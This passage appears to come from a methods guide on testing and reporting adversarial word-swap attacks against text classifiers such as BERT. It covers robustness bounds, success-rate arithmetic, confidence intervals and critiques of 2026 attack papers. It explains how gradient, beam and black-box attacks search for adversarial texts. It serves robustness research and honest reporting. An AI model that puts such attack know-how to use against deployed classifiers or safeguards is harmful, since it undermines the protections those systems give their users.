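Suppose a classifier labels 200 sentences correctly, and a gradient attack with $k = 3$ flips 40 of them. The other 160 make the classifier look 80% robust. The tester then works through the failures, removing each sentence once a test has settled it:

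| Test | Sentences settled | Robustness proved so far | Highest robustness still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 40 flipped | 0% | 80% |
| Candidate count | 30 with no permitted replacement | 15% | 80% |
| Every single swap | 12 flipped | 15% | 74% |
| Beam search with exact scores | 35 flipped | 15% | 56.5% |
| Recalibration | None | 15% | 56.5% |
| Certificates | 20 certified | 25% | 56.5% |

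The classifier's robustness is between 25% and 56.5%, down from the 80% estimated with the original attack, and 63 of the 200 sentences remain unresolved. At least 87 sentences have an adversarial text within the rules, and the original attack succeeded on at most 46% of such sentences.

Assuming the code is correct, the 12 sentences flipped by a single swap are evidence of bad rankings. The 35 flipped by beam search could be due to either bad scores or a bad search path, because the beam search changed both at once. Running greedy search with exact scores before widening the beam would have separated these two causes. Recalibration produced no evidence that overconfidence was hiding adversarial texts.

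The single-swap search also gives a lower bound on robustness at a smaller budget, $k = 1$. It found no successful swap for 118 of the 130 sentences it covered, and another 30 had no permitted replacements, so at least 148 of the 200 sentences are robust at that budget. The tester could get the exact number by running the same search on the 40 sentences that the original attack flipped.

More computation might settle the remaining 63 sentences. If each has 20 words and ten candidates per word, there are 1,159,200 texts to check per sentence. At 1,000 texts a second, checking them would take about 19 minutes for one sentence and 20 hours for all 63.

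## How to report attacks that failed

A reader can learn little from a failed attack without knowing which texts it could have produced and how it searched among them. Carlini and colleagues ask for a precise threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because nobody can disprove a claim of robustness without one. A threat model for word swaps needs a list of rules to define the permitted changes, although a single number can define them for images.

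### What to include

A report should give at least the following:

- The classifier, its tokenizer, any defence around it, and its accuracy on unaltered text.
- How the tester chose the inputs, how many there were, and how many the attack skipped for each reason.
- The edit budget, its unit (words, tokens or characters), and how a percentage becomes a whole number. Chan and colleagues round down, so at 5% a text of fewer than 20 tokens gets no edits at all.
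- The source of the replacements, every constraint with its threshold, and the number of candidates left. The median per text and the number of texts with none are especially useful.
- Whether the attack differentiates the loss or the margin, how it scores and searches, and when it checks the label.
- The number of forward and backward passes per text, and the random seeds.
- The diagnostic tests and their results, including tests that found no fault.

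A report should also define its symbols. Bouri and colleagues use $k$ for the number of near neighbours considered for each word, and a reader who took it for an edit budget would misread the result.

Query counts should include both successful and failed attacks. Yoo and colleagues follow the common practice of averaging queries over successful attacks only, but a failed attack often runs until it has nothing left to try. The average can therefore greatly underestimate the computation the whole test required.

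Carlini and colleagues also want testers to report every setting and how they chose it, and to release their code and the exact model they attacked. They mention that Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as testing them. For word swaps, the release should include the candidate sets, because a different version of a part-of-speech tagger or an embedding file can change the search space even when the stated rules stay the same.

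### Success rate and accuracy

Attack success rate leaves out the texts that the classifier already gets wrong, while accuracy under attack counts them as errors, so

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}) .$$

*WADBERT* reports both the attack success rate and the accuracy under attack. Its detector of malicious web requests was 99.71% accurate on one dataset, and the strongest attack succeeded on 35.10% of inputs, which reduced accuracy to 64.71%. The two measures give almost the same information here because the detector made so few mistakes before the attack.

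They can also rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Singh and colleagues give accuracies for the A2T attack on AG-News, from which the success rates follow:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 91.57% | 82.22% | 10.2% |
| BERT | 95.14% | 82.86% | 12.9% |

BERT was slightly more accurate under attack, but the attack's success rate, the share of correct predictions it flipped, was also higher against BERT. Someone deciding which classifier to deploy probably cares more about accuracy under attack, while someone studying how easily correct predictions break needs the success rate. Reporting the raw counts lets readers calculate both.

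Carlini and colleagues point out that papers define adversarial examples differently. Some require the classifier's original prediction to be correct, while others count any change in the predicted label. Under the second definition, an attack that corrects one of the classifier's mistakes can count as a success.

Skipped texts can also distort the success rate. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses only the predicted label and skips texts that look hard. It hides random words in several copies of a text, and if the label almost never changes, it skips the text without trying any synonyms. Suppose such an attack receives 100 correctly classified texts, skips 30 and flips 35 of the rest. Its success rate is 35% if the skipped texts count as failures and 50% if they are excluded. They should count as failures, because the attacker could have tried to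 flip them and chose not to. Texts with no permitted replacements also belong in the denominator, with their number reported separately.

### Success at each edit budget

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that an attack may do well at one perturbation budget and poorly at another, so a success rate at a single budget has limited value. It recommends plotting accuracy against the budget. For word swaps, the budget $k$ takes only a few values, so a table often suffices.

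Many papers instead report a success rate and the mean number of edits among successes. The mean leaves out every failure, which can make a stronger attack look worse. Suppose attack A flips 20 of 100 texts with 1.2 edits on average. Attack B flips the same 20 equally cheaply and 40 more, and averages 2.1 edits overall. One set of results that fits these figures is:

| Edits needed | Texts flipped by A | Texts flipped by B |
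|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 16 | 16 |
| At most 2 | 20 | 38 |
| At most 3 | 20 | 60 |
| More than 3, or none possible | 80 | 40 |

Attack B does at least as well as attack A at every budget. Its mean number of edits is higher only because it also succeeded on 40 harder texts, which took 2.55 edits each on average.

The last row matters because we can't tell from a failed attack how many edits the text needs. The number could be four or forty, or there may be no adversarial text at all. Statisticians call such values censored. Recording them as three, the limit of the search, would understate them, and recording them as zero would understate them even more. In the example, zeros would give A an average of 0.24 edits and B an average of 1.26. Singh and colleagues define their share of changed words as a mean over the whole test set, but the definition doesn't include a value for texts on which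 the attack failed.

A median can often include the failed attacks without guessing how many edits they would have needed. Attack B flips half of the 100 texts with at most three edits, so its median is three. Attack A flips fewer than half, so its median is "more than three, or none possible".

Wang and colleagues' histogram of HotFlip's results omits inputs that needed more than 16 swaps. They state this in the caption, but a final bar labeled "more than 16, or never" would also have shown how many there were.

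A deterministic greedy attack that checks the label after every swap produces the whole curve across edit budgets in one run. Joint methods usually need a separate run for each budget, because a run that allows three swaps may return a three-swap solution where one swap would have worked. For these methods, Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search over the budget for each input.

They also recommend extending the curve until the attack succeeds every time. That may never happen under synonym rules, so the tester can stop where the curve flattens and then examine the texts on which the attack still fails.

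A curve of attack success against the number of queries shows how much work the attacker needs, but not how much of the text the attacker has to change. Yoo and colleagues plotted such curves for film and Yelp reviews. Methods that start by ranking words succeeded more often at small query limits, but greedy and beam search overtook them at larger ones.

### How certain the numbers are

If an attack flips the classifier's label on none of 100 randomly sampled texts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3%. An attack with a true success rate of $p$ would fail on all 100 texts with probability $(1 - p)^{100}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.03. With 1,000 texts and no successes, the bound would be about 0.3%.

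The bound applies only to this attack with these settings. A stronger attack might flip the classifier's predictions on all 100 texts, and testing the weaker attack on more texts would not rule that out.

Liang and colleagues' rule for dropping texts uses the same arithmetic. The attack hides words at random in $N$ copies of a text. If every copy keeps its label, the attack takes $\delta^{1/N}$ as a lower bound on the share of all such copies that would keep it, where $\delta$ is the permitted risk of error. With 100 copies and a 5% risk, the bound is 97%. But an attacker looks for the few swaps that work, so a text can keep its label in almost every randomly altered copy and still have an adversarial version that differs by only two synonyms.

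Carlini and colleagues give the more extreme example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

Success rates above zero need intervals too. If an attack flips 20 of 100 texts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 13% to 29%. A certified share measured on a sample has the same kind of uncertainty because each certificate applies to only one text, as Carlini and colleagues stress.

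Attacks that make random choices add a second source of variation, so the tester should run them with several seeds and report the range of success rates. The tester can also pool successes across runs, because an adversarial text counts no matter which run found it, but the report should then state the total computation. If five runs on the same 100 texts flip about 30 each and 38 different texts in total, the report should say "38 texts in five runs", because "a success rate of 38%" would overstate what a single run achieves.

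### Comparing attacks on the same texts

Two attacks should face the same texts, with the results matched text by text. Suppose attack A flips 60 of 200 texts and attack B flips 70. These totals could come from quite different results:

| Outcome | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks flip the text | 60 | 30 |
| Only A flips it | 0 | 30 |
| Only B flips it | 10 | 40 |
| Neither flips it | 130 | 100 |

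Only the texts on which the attacks disagree can show which is better. If the attacks were equally good, A and B would be equally likely to succeed on each of these texts. One attack would succeed on all ten by chance about 0.2% of the time, so the first case is good evidence that B is stronger. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 would happen about 28% of the time, so the second case is weak evidence.

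The classifier does worse in the second case, however, because the attacks together flip 100 texts. That leaves 50% of its correct predictions unchanged, compared with 65% in the first case. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this combined figure, which counts a text as broken if any attack flips it. The figure also gives a single basis for comparing two defences when each does better against a different attack.

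Small differences between percentages often represent only a few texts. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) create adversarial texts on substitute models and choose the most promising ones to send to the target. Against BERT on AG-News, the attack succeeded 58.8% of the time with this selection step and 58.4% without it. BERT correctly classified 93.0% of the 500 sampled texts, so the gap is about two texts.

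A comparison of two classifiers under the same attack should use only texts that both label correctly. Otherwise the more accurate classifier is also tested on texts that only it labels correctly, and these may be the ones closest to its decision boundary.

### What papers reported in 2026

Most of the recent word-swap papers here study black-box attacks, where queries are the scarce resource, and their reporting follows from that:

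| Study | Main result | Limit on edits | Limit on queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Accuracy under attack | None | Set indirectly, by the number of generations |
| Liu and colleagues, *SEP-Attack* | Success rate | Distance of 0.15 | 10 for transferred texts, 100 for other attacks |
| Liang and colleagues | Success rate | A share of words that depends on the queries left | 100 in the main comparison |
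| *WADBERT* | Both | Not stated with the results | Not stated with the results |

*LBA* (2026) also sets a hard limit on queries. It treats a low share of changed words as one aspect of a good adversarial text, along with fluency and similarity to the original. A failure under these rules means the attack ran out of queries, which doesn't directly show whether it could succeed within a budget of two or three swaps.

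Liang and colleagues do limit edits, but the limit moves. With $L$ words in the text and $B$ queries left, the largest share of words the attack may change is

$$h = \min\left(h_{\max},\; h_{\text{base}} + \frac{B}{L}\right) .$$

If $h_{\text{base}}$ is 10% and $h_{\max}$ is 30%, the edit limit starts to fall from 30% when fewer than four queries remain for a 20-word text, or fewer than 40 for a 200-word text. A reader can't convert this changing limit to a single value of $k$, so the report would need to give the number of changed words for each successful attack.

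These papers follow some of Carlini and colleagues' advice. Singh and colleagues, *SEP-Attack* and *WADBERT* all report clean accuracy, and *SEP-Attack* also states its sample size and defines its success rate over correctly classified texts. *SEP-Attack* plots its curve against the number of queries, and Liang and colleagues likewise set out to make comparisons at several query budgets. The results tables in Singh and colleagues, *SEP-Attack* and *WADBERT* give single figures without intervals, and none of the tables breaks success down by number of edits.

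Some papers also report conflicting figures. *SEP-Attack* gives its success rate against BERT on Yelp as 93.0% in the main comparison and 99.1% in the ablation table. Without the selection step the rate was 92.7%, so the step added either 0.3 or 6.4 points. The main result on IMDB is also 99.1%, so a copying error is likely. Singh and colleagues give their population size as 60 in the text and 20 in the table of settings. Readers could resolve such conflicts quickly if papers released their code and logs of each attacked text.

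The problem extends beyond word swaps. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine success rates for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model produce output that its safeguards should prevent. They argue that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on comparing unlike quantities, or on measurements that don't capture what they should.

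### Wording that fits the evidence

The wording of a result should go no further than the evidence behind it:

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Attack A failed on a text | "Attack A found no adversarial text within three swaps" |
| Several different attacks failed | "None of the attacks tested found an adversarial text within three swaps" |
| An exhaustive check or certificate | "No permitted text within three swaps changes the label" |
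| Recalibration made a failed attack succeed | "The classifier's confidence had hidden adversarial texts from this attack" |

"The model is robust" claims more than a failed attack shows, because it leaves out the budget, the candidate set and the group of texts. HotFlip's 2% success rate on film reviews doesn't make the classifier 98% robust. *WADBERT* concludes that its detector "retains reasonable robustness" against four black-box attacks. Reporting instead that the attacks lowered the detector's accuracy to between 68% and 84% would give readers more information and let them judge its robustness themselves.

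The word "certified" should be kept for proofs. *Evaluating the Evaluators* describes a model "certified as robust" with a weak attack that a better attack could still fool, but an attack can't certify anything. Its failures set a ceiling on robustness:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack} .$$

Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the classifier labels correctly in every permitted version. The three figures must cover the same classifier, inputs, budget and candidates. A report that has both outer figures should give them together, as in the 200-sentence example. If a later attack lowers the upper figure, Carlini and colleagues want future papers to cite the new value instead of the one originally published.

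An explanation for a failed attack, such as a saturated gradient or a robust model, is a hypothesis until a test supports it. Carlini and colleagues observe that attacks very often fail only because someone applied them incorrectly. A tester without evidence for a cause can list the likely causes and the tests that would distinguish them.

With invented figures, a short report of a failed attack might read:

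> HotFlip attacked a BERT sentiment classifier on the 450 sentences it labelled correctly out of 500 randomly sampled test sentences (90.0% accuracy). The attack could replace up to three words, each once, with single-token synonyms that had the same part of speech and a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 in the counter-fitted space. These rules left a median of 22 replacements per sentence and none in 36 sentences. The search was greedy and deterministic, used the gradient of the margin, and made one forward and one backward pass per swap, plus a final forward pass to check the label. It flipped 27 sentences within one swap, 45 within two and 63 within three (14.0%, with a 95% interval of 11.1% to 17.5%). It found no adversarial text for the other 387 sentences, so accuracy under HotFlip was 77.4%. Testing every one-word swap flipped 18 of these 387, and a beam search of width eight with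 exact margins flipped 45 more. Robust accuracy on the sample is therefore at most 64.8%. It is at least 7.2%, because only the 36 sentences without replacements are proven robust. On the 18 sentences that one swap could flip, HotFlip ranked a working swap too low. Curvature and flat gradients are both possible causes, and no test has yet separated them. The code, model, candidate sets and altered texts accompany this report.
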